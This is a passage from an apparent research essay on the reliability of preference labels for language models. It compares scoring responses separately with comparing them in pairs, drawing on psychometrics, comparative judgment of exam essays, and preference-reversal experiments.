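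These results concern general quality, and differences in values might be easier or harder to score. The advantage of comparison depended on the judge and the task. On a sample of 500 prompts, separate scores from the stronger model GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4% of the possible improvement. In a stricter test, which used four responses per prompt and accounted for how much work the judge did, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

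One remedy is to keep more of the information in a model's judgment by averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. A model that chooses a score from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each number before it reports one. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3. It will most likely report a 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses this method and reports that separate scores then contradict direct comparisons less often.

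A tie can also be the right answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored paired responses out of 10, and the average scores differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points. Neither difference was statistically significant. The same models still picked winners when they compared the responses, and on many questions with almost no gap in scores, they picked a different winner when they judged again. Without a "tie" option or repeated judgments, a comparative label may turn noise into a preference.

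### Errors that remain after subtraction

Even a fine scale that measures the right attribute has errors, and subtracting one score from another makes them larger. If a labeller's scores for family duty are typically off by one point, the difference between two scores is typically off by 1.41 points, because the variances of independent errors add. If the errors are normally distributed, the labels would put A and B, whose true scores are three points apart, in the wrong order only 2% of the time. They would put two responses half a point apart in the wrong order 36% of the time.

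Psychologists summarise the size of errors in a number called reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences and not from error. The reliability of a difference follows from that of the labels in a few steps. Take many preference pairs, and suppose that the labels for the first and second responses both have variance σ² and reliability R, that they correlate at ρ across the pairs, and that their errors are independent. Then:

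- The variance of the observed difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ).
- The error variance of each label is σ²(1 − R), so the error variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − R).
- The rest of the variance, 2σ²(R − ρ), comes from true differences between the responses.

Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the classical formula:

Reliability of the difference = (R − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

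A shared topic raises ρ. Both responses to the care-home prompt will probably score fairly high on family duty, and both responses to a question about printer settings will score low, so much of one response's label can be predicted from the other's. The table splits the variance of labels with a reliability of 0.85 into a part that both responses share, a part that truly differs between them, and error. Its last column assumes that true differences and errors follow bell curves and that neither position in the pair scores higher on average.

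| Correlation ρ | Shared by both responses | Really different | Error | Reliability of the difference | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 0.85 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.85 | 85% | 0% | 15% | 0 | 50% |

A reliability of 0.85, which would look good in a published audit, mostly reflects agreement about which prompts involve family duty if ρ is 0.8. The labels then give little information about which response expresses more family duty. Adding more topics to the dataset would raise both R and ρ without making the differences more reliable. A researcher should therefore report how reliable the labels are within prompts.

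The shared part can be large. In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, which implies that the scores of two responses to the same prompt correlate at roughly 0.7. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts.

Psychology experiments have produced even more extreme cases. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower if the word names a different colour. Researchers subtract the reaction time without a conflicting word from the reaction time with one to measure how well each person ignores the word. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, the separate reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but scores based on the difference had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25. People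 who are fast in one condition are also fast in the other, and subtraction removes this shared speed. *The reliability paradox* explains that experimenters subtract a baseline because they expect this correlation, so the difference will normally contain a larger proportion of error.

Unreliable differences can mislead a researcher about which causes matter. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated studies that compare siblings, who share a family as two responses share a prompt. They set the true causal effect at 0.3 and gave family background no influence on the result. When the measure of the cause had a reliability of 0.6 and siblings' scores on it correlated at 0.6, the estimated effect was zero. With a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs of siblings, about 90% of the simulated studies found statistically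 significant signs of a family influence that didn't exist. Someone who relates judges' choices to differences between noisy value labels could similarly conclude, wrongly, that the judges hardly care about values.

### Using the same labeller for both responses

A strict labeller might give A a 4 for family duty while a lenient one gives B a 4, so subtracting the labels gives zero when the true difference is three points. In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Cronbach and Furby (1970) require only that two scores share a common scale before one is subtracted from the other; the scores need not measure the same trait. If one person labels both responses, any constant strictness or leniency cancels out of the difference.

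Subtracting the labels can also remove some of the random error. Cronbach and Furby call two scores "linked" if they come from the same sitting or the same observer. A labeller in a generous mood may score both responses too high, and this shared error cancels in the difference. If labelling both responses in one sitting raised the observed correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example above, the reliability of the difference would double from 0.25 to 0.50. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* gives the general formula for such cases.

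Correlation helped in Thurstone's law because it came from shared random fluctuation, but it can hurt here because separate labels share a true component, the topic, and have independent errors. Showing both responses at once is one way to make the errors shared, but a labeller who remembers the first response while scoring the second no longer gives a pure single-text label.

### The dispute over difference scores

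Cronbach and Furby concluded that gain scores, the differences between test scores before and after a treatment, are "rarely useful", and extended the argument to differences between any two variables. They objected partly because an error in either score also becomes an error in the difference, so researchers who select the largest differences will also select many large errors. If the differences have a reliability of 0.25 and an average of zero, an observed difference of two points corresponds to a true difference of half a point on average. Cronbach and Furby recommended estimates that correct for this.

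Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, replied that the textbook case was unfairly pessimistic because it assumes that both tests have the same variance and reliability, which they show to be the least favourable case. In one of their examples, tests with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give a difference with a reliability of 0.89, because scores on the more reliable test vary ten times as widely. They accept that many difference scores are unreliable, but argue that being a difference does not in itself make a score unreliable.

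Their argument about variances offers little help with preference pairs. If both responses come from the same language model in random order, their labels have the same variance and reliability by construction, so the pessimistic case is the realistic one. Edwards (1994) argued more broadly, against defenders of difference scores, that positively correlated measures with modest reliabilities are common in research. The dispute has no general answer because the formula gives a reliability for the difference anywhere from zero to the full reliability of the labels, depending on ρ.

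If labellers' errors are independent, averaging four labellers per response would raise the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.57, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.75. The gain is smaller if labellers share a misunderstanding, such as treating every mention of family as a sign of family duty. Averaging nine runs of the same language model has the same problem, because it reduces the model's random variation but not its consistent mistakes.

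Low reliability also matters less for some purposes than for others. Lord (1958) pointed out in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* that a difference can be useful even if its reliability is very low by conventional standards, and calculated how often it leads to a correct judgment about an individual student. In the table above, labels whose differences have a reliability of 0.25 order two thirds of the pairs correctly. That may be enough to choose pairs for closer inspection, but not to explain a particular choice.

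The reliability of the difference can be irrelevant when averaging over a whole dataset. Suppose that every chosen response scores exactly 0.2 points higher on family duty than the rejected one, and that each label is typically off by one point. The true differences don't vary, so the reliability of the measured differences is zero. But over 1,000 pairs the average would typically be off by only 0.045 points, so the 0.2-point gap would be easy to detect. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, discuss this apparent paradox, which other researchers first described in 1975. Statistical power depends on the total variance of the differences, whereas reliability depends on how much of that variance comes from true differences rather than error. Cronbach and Furby themselves accept the difference between two group averages as the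 best estimate of the average change.

Graded labels on single texts can show whether chosen responses express more family duty than rejected ones on average, even if the labels are poor at ordering individual pairs. But an average difference of zero, like an even vote, may occur because judges disagree about duty, not because they are indifferent to it.

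## Comparative judgment of student work on the same task

Exam boards can have a marker score each essay on its own, or have judges compare essays in pairs and choose the better one. Educational researchers call the second method comparative judgment. Its results are relevant to preference pairs because all the essays answer the same question and researchers have often scored the same student work both ways.

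### From pairs of essays to a scale

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, describe a typical exercise. They took 150 handwritten essays from a GCSE English exam, which students in England sit at about 16, and recruited 15 experienced examiners. Software paired the essays at random. Each examiner judged 100 pairs, so each essay appeared in 20 of the 1,500 comparisons. For each pair, the examiner had to pick the essay that showed the better performance, with no ties allowed. The instructions told examiners to judge each essay as a whole and not to re-mark the essays to reach a decision.

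A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then converts the choices into a score for each essay. Chains of comparisons link all the essays, so their scores share one scale, measured in logits. An essay one logit above another should win 73% of the comparisons between them.

Each score has a standard error. Researchers summarise these errors in the scale separation reliability, or SSR. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, give the formula:

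SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. If SD is 2 logits and every standard error is 0.8, the SSR is (4 − 0.64) / 4, or 0.84. Like the reliability of a label, the SSR estimates how much of the variance comes from true differences. Differences between topics can inflate the reliability of labels on a mixed set of prompts, but not the SSR for essays on one exam question, because those essays share a topic.

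Researchers also check each judge with two misfit statistics, infit and outfit, which measure how surprising the judge's choices are given the scale produced from all the judges' decisions. Suppose the model gives essay A a 90% chance of beating essay B. A judge who picks A scores 0.11 for that comparison, and a judge who picks B scores 9. Outfit is the average of a judge's scores. It is about 1 for someone who chooses as the model predicts, and researchers often accept values from 0.5 to 1.5. Infit is similar but gives more weight to close pairs. Walland and Benton removed one of their 15 examiners for misfit, which reduced the average number of comparisons per essay from 20 to 18.67.

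### How many comparisons a reliable scale needs

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments. They concluded that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, but 26 to 37 for a reliability of 0.90.

Kinnear and colleagues repeated the exercise with 101 datasets, about three quarters of them from education. They recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are pieces of work. Since every comparison involves two pieces, each one then appears in about 20 comparisons. They also recommend aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

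The higher threshold comes from a second check, split-halves reliability. Researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups, fit a separate scale to each group's choices and correlate the two sets of scores. Across the 101 datasets, the median SSR was 0.91 but the median split-halves correlation was only 0.79, partly because each half has only half the data. To allow for this, Kinnear and colleagues also calculated the SSR from half the judges. When that SSR was above 0.8, the two halves' scores correlated above 0.7 in 32 of 35 datasets. In an unpublished study with nine novice judges, the SSR was 0.76 but the halves correlated at only 0.26, so a different group of novices might have produced a very different scale.

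Some early results looked much better than these. Alastair Pollitt, who introduced comparative judgment to educational assessment, developed an adaptive version in which software uses earlier results to choose the next pair. The software pairs essays of similar quality more often, because comparing the best essay with the worst has a predictable result and adds little information. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) recount in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that researchers repeatedly claimed this version was more reliable than conventional marking and needed far fewer comparisons than random pairing.

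Bramley and Wheadon showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate scale separation reliability (SSR) so much that even random data produce values above 0.8. To see how this might happen, suppose that judges decide every comparison by flipping a coin. After four rounds in which essays meet others with the same record, one essay in 16 has won every time and another has lost every time. The software now pairs the winning essay with other winning essays. If it loses, the model lowers its score only a little because the opponent is also rated highly. A few comparisons between the winning and losing essays would show that they are equally good, but the software avoids those pairs.

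In Kinnear and colleagues' datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per piece of work, SSR averaged 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* calls the adaptive method a game-changing innovation but acknowledges that investigators found a problem in its adaptive component.

### Comparing essays and marking them

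In Walland and Benton's data, examiners took an average of 8.92 minutes to mark an essay with a full mark scheme and 3.65 minutes to compare two essays. But comparison takes longer overall because each essay has to appear in many pairs. Walland and Benton also tried a simplified "levels-only" form of marking, in which examiners gave each essay a score from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. This took 3.13 minutes per essay.

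As an outside check, the last column of the table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
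| Comparison | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Levels-only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Scores from 18.67 comparisons per essay had a correlation of 0.74 with the other essay, compared with 0.64 for a single marker on the same essays. The difference is statistically significant, but the comparisons took almost four times as long. Three levels-only marks per essay did nearly as well as the comparisons, in about the time one marker needs for the full scheme.

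Some of these figures are only roughly comparable. Walland and Benton gave each new method a different set of essays, calculated reliability differently for comparisons and marks, and took the reliability of the full mark scheme from earlier research. The correlations of the new methods did not differ significantly from one another. The outside measure does not appear to favour marking, even though markers scored the other essay in the ordinary way. Walland and Benton report a follow-up in which judges scored that essay by comparison as well, and this made no difference.

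The success of levels-only marking suggests that comparative judgment owes much of its advantage to the number of people who judge each essay. Benton and Gallacher raised this possibility in 2018 in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, a later preprint on their claim, explains that they applied statistical modelling to ordinary marks from several markers. They concluded that the modelling accounts for much of the apparent advantage of comparison.

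This gives some reason to think that several people who score each care-home response alone may recover the difference as well as people who compare the two. However, essays from a national exam range from very weak to excellent, so a scale with a few levels can separate many of them. Two responses from one language model may differ by much less than one level.

Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, summarise their research group's studies of the two methods in mathematics and science. When they scored the same student work by comparison and by marking, the scores always correlated positively and often highly. Correlations with standard tests of the same concepts were generally modest, which they attribute partly to the tests' poor quality.

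### What judges attend to

A holistic instruction leaves judges free to decide what makes an essay good. In *Validity of Comparative Judgment Scores*, Lesterhuis, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) had 64 judges in Belgium compare argumentative essays that students at the end of secondary school had written about having children, organ donation or stress at school. After each of the 2,599 comparisons, the software prompted the judge for a brief explanation. Judges mentioned argumentation in 57% of comparisons, organisation in 56%, the use of language in 23%, and layout (a category that includes length) in 17%.

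The judges fell into four types. One type mentioned language especially often, another mentioned the use of sources especially often, a third mentioned many aspects, and a fourth mentioned few. But a judge's type explained only 2% of the variation in whether they mentioned argumentation and 11% of the variation in whether they mentioned layout. Lesterhuis and colleagues suggest that the pair of texts being compared strongly influences which aspects judges mention. They cite a study by Humphry and Heldsinger in which judges more often based their choices on sentence structure, spelling and grammar when comparing weaker texts. For stronger texts, the judges referred more to the intended audience, setting and characters.

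These essays, like responses A and B, took positions on contested questions. The researchers sorted the judges' explanations into seven categories, none of which was agreement with an essay's position. A judge who favours organ donation may find arguments for it better supported, and that explanation would count as argumentation. The study therefore can't show whether the judges' own values influenced their choices.

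Judges' explanations also depend on what they notice and are willing to admit. Experiments avoid this problem by changing one feature of a script, a student's booklet of exam answers. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) reports such an experiment with a GCSE physical education exam marked out of 60. The researchers chose 40 scripts, ten for each of four features, and had volunteers copy them by hand with and without a specified change, except that for handwriting they compared the original script with a more legible copy. None of the changes should have raised a script's mark under the official scheme. Ten examiners who did not know about the changes then ranked scripts in packs of four, and none saw both versions of any script.

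Replacing wrong answers with blanks lowered a script's score by the equivalent of about 5.2 marks, although blanks and wrong answers both earn zero. Making the handwriting easier to read raised the score by about 4.7 marks, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Correcting spelling, punctuation and grammar added about 1.3 marks, and removing crossings-out and other untidiness added about one. Neither effect was statistically significant, but with only ten scripts per feature, the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for removing untidiness runs from a loss of roughly six marks to a gain of roughly eight.

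An earlier experiment with chemistry scripts gave similar results for two of these features. In *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*, Bramley (2009) found that blanks lowered scores by about two marks compared with wrong answers, though this was not statistically significant, and that the quality of the written English had little influence. Neither experiment varied the length of the answers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of length, one of the most obvious differences between chatbot responses.

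The preference for wrong answers over blanks may also affect choices between chatbot responses. If it does, a response that confidently gets care-home fees wrong could beat one that leaves the subject out.

Judges shown two scripts side by side may still score each one separately instead of comparing them directly. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes pilot exercises in which judges mostly went through scripts question by question and gave more weight to questions worth more marks. The *Editorial* (2022) of an issue of the journal Research Matters reports that some judges, although told not to mark, found they could reach a decision only by marking. Such a judge picks the script with the higher score, so the preference depends only on the difference between two separately assigned scores.

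### Whether expert agreement settles what the scale measures

A scale is valid, meaning it measures the intended attribute, only if the judges respond to that attribute. The handwriting result shows why high reliability does not guarantee this. If every examiner slightly favours legible scripts, their choices will agree and the SSR will be high, but the scale will partly measure handwriting. Adding more examiners would make the scale more precise without removing the effect of handwriting.

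No checklist fully captures a quality like good writing, but defenders of comparative judgment argue that experts know it when they see it. Each expert notices somewhat different things, and on this view their pooled choices represent a consensus that is the best available definition of quality. Whitehouse (2012), in *Testing the validity of judgements*, gives this view some support. Teachers who compared geography essays explained their choices in the language of the official objectives and mark schemes, which suggests that they had a shared idea of quality.

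Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, dispute the idea that expert judges make the method "intrinsically valid". They also argue that its advocates treat the psychology behind it superficially, including the claim that people are better at comparing than at judging things singly. Jones and Inglis list three objections that Kelly and colleagues make to the argument from expertise:

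- It is unclear who counts as an expert, and studies use different definitions.
- People without expertise, such as school students, sometimes produce similar scales.
- Researchers remove misfitting judges, who may simply have a different idea of quality, although the method is supposed to rely on expert judgment.

Jones and Inglis largely agree that validity needs evidence, and say they always thought so. In several of their studies of mathematics, research mathematicians and people who had not studied the subject since age 16 judged the same work. The non-experts' choices were unreliable and produced scores that correlated only modestly with the experts', which suggests that the mathematicians' expertise affected their judgments. In another set of studies, secondary students' scores for mathematical work were related to their numeracy but not to their writing skills. Primary pupils' scores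 were related to both, so judges may have rewarded good writing in a test meant to measure mathematics.

This evidence answers the second objection fairly well, but not the third. It also suggests that validity depends on who judges and what they judge. *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* (Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about English essays by second-language learners. Three groups of judges, one crowdsourced, one recruited from a community and one trained, compared the same 25 essays. The judges' comments suggest that the groups' scales were not equally valid.

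Appealing to experts is much harder for the care-home pair. A social worker may know more than the judge about care homes, but nobody is an accepted authority on how much children owe their parents. If the aim is to predict choices, it is reasonable to say that the judges can't be wrong, since a preference dataset is supposed to record what people prefer. But this doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure the value signal, because a choice based on tone or length is just as genuine a preference as one based on duty.

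### From exam scripts to preference pairs

The exam results show that people can reliably order answers to a single question, so a shared topic doesn't by itself make judgments unreliable. But reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. Scores in comparative judgment typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 logits, according to Kinnear and colleagues. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 logits, comparing each answer with 20 randomly chosen others gives a reliability of about 0.9. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same number of comparisons gives a reliability of only about 0.5. Scores for responses that one language model writes to the same prompt may well have a standard deviation closer to 0.5 than to 2.

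Reliability also depends on whether the judges look for the same qualities. Examiners share training and a mark scheme, while people who choose between chatbot responses may have neither. The nearest parallel in Kinnear and colleagues' data is a set of taste tests in which members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas. These had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per product, perhaps because people like different foods. People could disagree at least as much about values.

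Misfit also means something different when judges disagree about values. An examiner who constantly contradicts the others may be careless or misunderstand the task, but someone who contradicts most judges of care-home responses may put independence before duty. Removing such judges would make the data more consistent, but the data would no longer represent those judges' values.

The largest difference is the number of comparisons. Each response in the HH-RLHF dataset appears in only one comparison, and putting each response in 20 would take 3.2 million comparisons instead of 160,000. Judges would also need many more responses to each prompt, or would have to compare answers to different questions.

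Exam researchers have a method for pairs that never recur. They use it to find out whether one year's exam was harder than another's, so that grades keep the same meaning. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes the method, called simplified pairs. Judges compare several hundred pairs of scripts, one from each exam, and each script usually appears only once. Researchers then use logistic regression to relate the judges' choices to the scripts' original marks. If judges are equally likely to choose either script when the one from exam A has four more marks, exam A was about four marks easier.

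This design produces no new scores, and it works only because each script already has a mark. Applying it to preference pairs would mean labeling every response for family duty and relating the judges' choices to the differences between labels. This could show how strongly duty predicts choices on average, but it would rely on labels of single texts, including the errors that don't cancel when one label is subtracted from another.

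A researcher could use the full method to test those labels on a few prompts. For example, 20 varied responses to the care-home prompt would need 200 comparisons for each response to appear in 20. The judges should answer "Which response puts more weight on family duty?" instead of saying which they prefer, because the question determines what the scale is meant to measure. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues describe a possible next step, benchmark rating, in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*. In this method, raters compare each new text with a few texts that represent different levels. Responses from the finished scale could serve as the benchmarks, so later raters would need to read only one new response at a time.

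## Experiments in which people rate items alone and compare them in pairs

When researchers scored student work both by marking and by comparison, the two methods usually produced similar rankings. But psychologists and economists have found cases where people prefer one item when they judge each alone and the other when they see the two together.

### The two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and others saw only one, and all of them said how much they would pay. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

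| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $4 difference between the dictionaries seen alone could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in that difference from one row to the other is highly significant.

In a second experiment, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had average grades of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had average grades of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both offered the more experienced candidate $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the more experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

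Hsee explains both results by how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The number of entries therefore has little effect on the price of a dictionary seen alone. When students see both dictionaries, they can tell that one has twice as many entries. As a check on this explanation, students in the programmer experiment who had seen one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, from 1 to 4. The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY programs.

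### What raters need to know to judge an item alone

An attribute that is hard to judge alone may become easy if the rater learns what values it usually takes. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999). They had 294 students each rate, from 0 to 10, one university applicant who had taken an unfamiliar exam. Some students knew nothing about the distribution of scores, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

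| What the student knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew neither the average score nor the range rated the worst and best possible applicants less than a point apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those who knew the average distinguished applicants above it from applicants below it, but not applicants on the same side. Only the students who knew the range gave significantly different ratings to all four scores.

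Telling people the usual range of an attribute can remove a reversal. In another experiment, students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Students who saw both would pay more for the 5-disc player, which had the better sound ($228 against $204). Students who saw only one would pay more for the 20-disc player ($256 against $212). The experimenters then told other students that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% in most players. These students priced the 5-disc player higher whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

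This is encouraging for single-text labels. A labeller who has never seen other answers to the care-home question may have little idea whether response A puts unusual weight on family duty. Two examples, one that strongly stresses duty and one that strongly stresses independence, could show the labeller how much answers vary. Labellers probably need less help judging whether the response recommends that the mother move in, because that is clear from the text.

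According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people who evaluate an item alone tend to compare it with what they think is average for its category, while people who evaluate two items together rely more on comparing them with each other. Hsee and colleagues use this to explain another reversal. People who saw one problem at a time rated cyanide fishing in coral reefs as more important than multiple myeloma, a cancer of the elderly, but people who saw both rated the cancer as more important. Those who saw only one problem apparently considered the cancer minor for a health problem and the fishing serious for an environmental one.

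Labels for family duty could shift in the same way. A moderately dutiful answer about a care home might get a 3 because answers on that topic usually mention duty, while an answer about printer settings might get a 4 for a passing remark about phoning one's mother. This would distort comparisons across prompts, but it should do less harm within a preference pair, where both responses belong to the same category and the labeller applies the same standard to both.

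### Shared features in the judge's mind

A shared topic cancels in the Bradley-Terry model even if the judge is unaware of it. Houston and Sherman (1995), in *Cancellation and Focus*, propose that people do something similar mentally when they choose. In their model, a judge starts from one option and matches its features with those of the other. The judge then ignores the features that both options share and gives extra weight to those that only the starting option has.

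The extra weight means the starting point can affect the choice. Suppose two care-home responses give mostly the same advice, but each has one useful suggestion the other lacks. The response the judge starts from has an advantage because its suggestion counts for more. If each response instead contained one mistake, the response the judge starts from would be at a disadvantage. Showing the responses in random order stops this effect from favouring either one across a dataset, but the starting point can still decide individual pairs.

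Dhar and Sherman (1996), in *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, build on this model and propose that the process it describes also affects how attractive a whole set of options seems. A judge comparing two excellent responses with one flaw each might think mainly about the flaws. The record of the choice would not show this, since it contains only the winner.

If judges ignore what two responses share, comparing them focuses the judges' attention on how the responses differ. But those differences include tone and length as well as values, and nothing in the model implies that values would gain the most attention.

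### How much of a reversal is error

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between two gambles can contradict the prices they put on them. One gamble offers a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. David Grether and Charles Plott made this reversal well known among economists in 1979. Some researchers concluded that people construct preferences when asked rather than holding stable ones.

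Experiments that compare people's choices between gambles with the prices they set for them change two things at once. People see the gambles together when they choose and usually think about them one at a time when they set prices, and they also answer a different kind of question. In Hsee and colleagues' experiments with dictionaries, programmers and CD players, everyone named an amount of money, so only the presence of the other item can explain the reversal.

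In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) ask how much inconsistency random error could produce if preferences were stable. Suppose everyone values a gamble at exactly $12 and so prefers a certain $14. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $2 in prices, 69% will choose the $14 and 84% will price the gamble below $14, even though everyone's preference is the same in both tasks.

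Error that is equally likely in either direction cannot make one person choose the less preferred option more than half the time. But in a group, it can lead most people to choose one option while most give the other a higher price. Suppose half the group prefers option J and always chooses it, but names prices so erratically that J gets the higher price only half the time. The other half prefers option S and always gives it the higher price, but chooses almost at random. J then wins 75% of the choices but gets the higher price 25% of the time. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that this 50-point difference is the largest that stable preferences and symmetric error allow. The limit is tighter if the size of people's errors is unrelated to what they prefer.

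They applied these limits to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70–80% of the experiments, more people chose the safer option than priced it higher, as expected from the older literature. But even with their strictest assumptions, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones differed significantly from what stable preferences could produce.

The recent papers, however, recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allows a more powerful test. That test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The deviations had no consistent direction, since choices were more cautious than prices in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half. The test assumes that preferences and errors follow bell curves, so some rejections may be due to that assumption being wrong.

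Random error is a poor explanation for the dictionary result. The order of the average prices reversed, and errors that average out to zero widen the spread of prices without changing their average.

The earliest demonstration that Hsee and colleagues describe is also hard to explain by error. People imagined a dispute with a neighbour and considered two settlements, one that gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another that gave each $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher, so at most 29% favoured the unequal one. The difference of at least 46 points is just within the 50-point limit. Under the tighter limits, however, if 75% choose the unequal settlement, at least 37.5% should favour it in the ratings, which is more than the 29% observed at most.

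People can see that a settlement is unequal without comparing it to another, but they cannot easily tell whether $600 is a good result. Fairness therefore counted for more in the separate ratings. Comparing the settlements made fairness count for less than money, so comparison does not necessarily lead people to give more weight to values.

### A test against real votes

A reversal does not show which of the two judgments is better. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, tested both against real votes. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide by referendum whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants, and sent voters a short description of each applicant beforehand. The researchers gave people from the same population similar descriptions of invented applicants. Some saw one applicant at a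 time and others saw two side by side. The researchers then compared the estimated effects of attributes such as country of origin on the survey answers with their effects on the real votes.

A design that showed two applicants side by side as lists of attributes came closest to the real effects, with estimates within two percentage points on average. It did so even though the voters had accepted or rejected each applicant separately.

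The study is better evidence about values than most, since prejudice and ideas of fairness probably influenced the votes. But it tested whether surveys can predict average effects across many people, so it does not show that a side-by-side judgment is more accurate for a particular pair. The applicants also differed in a few listed attributes, while two chatbot responses can differ in many ways that nobody has listed.

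### Ratings and choices for texts on the same topic

In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues had annotators judge the quality of 6,300 short arguments about debate topics one at a time and, independently, pick the better argument in 14,000 pairs. The researchers described the results of the two methods as surprisingly consistent.

An experiment with chatbot responses seems to contradict this. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, people saw pairs of the same responses and chose the better one or called them equal. To compare the two methods, the researchers counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner. They repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, as the judge instead of people.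 They reported that ratings and choices disagreed for about 60% of pairs in both cases.

The full results, regrouped here by type of agreement, show that most of the disagreement involves ties:

| Result for the pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (about 42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie by both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
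| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Separate ratings and pairwise choices gave opposite winners in only about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for GPT-3.5. When both gave a winner, people's ratings and choices agreed 66% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

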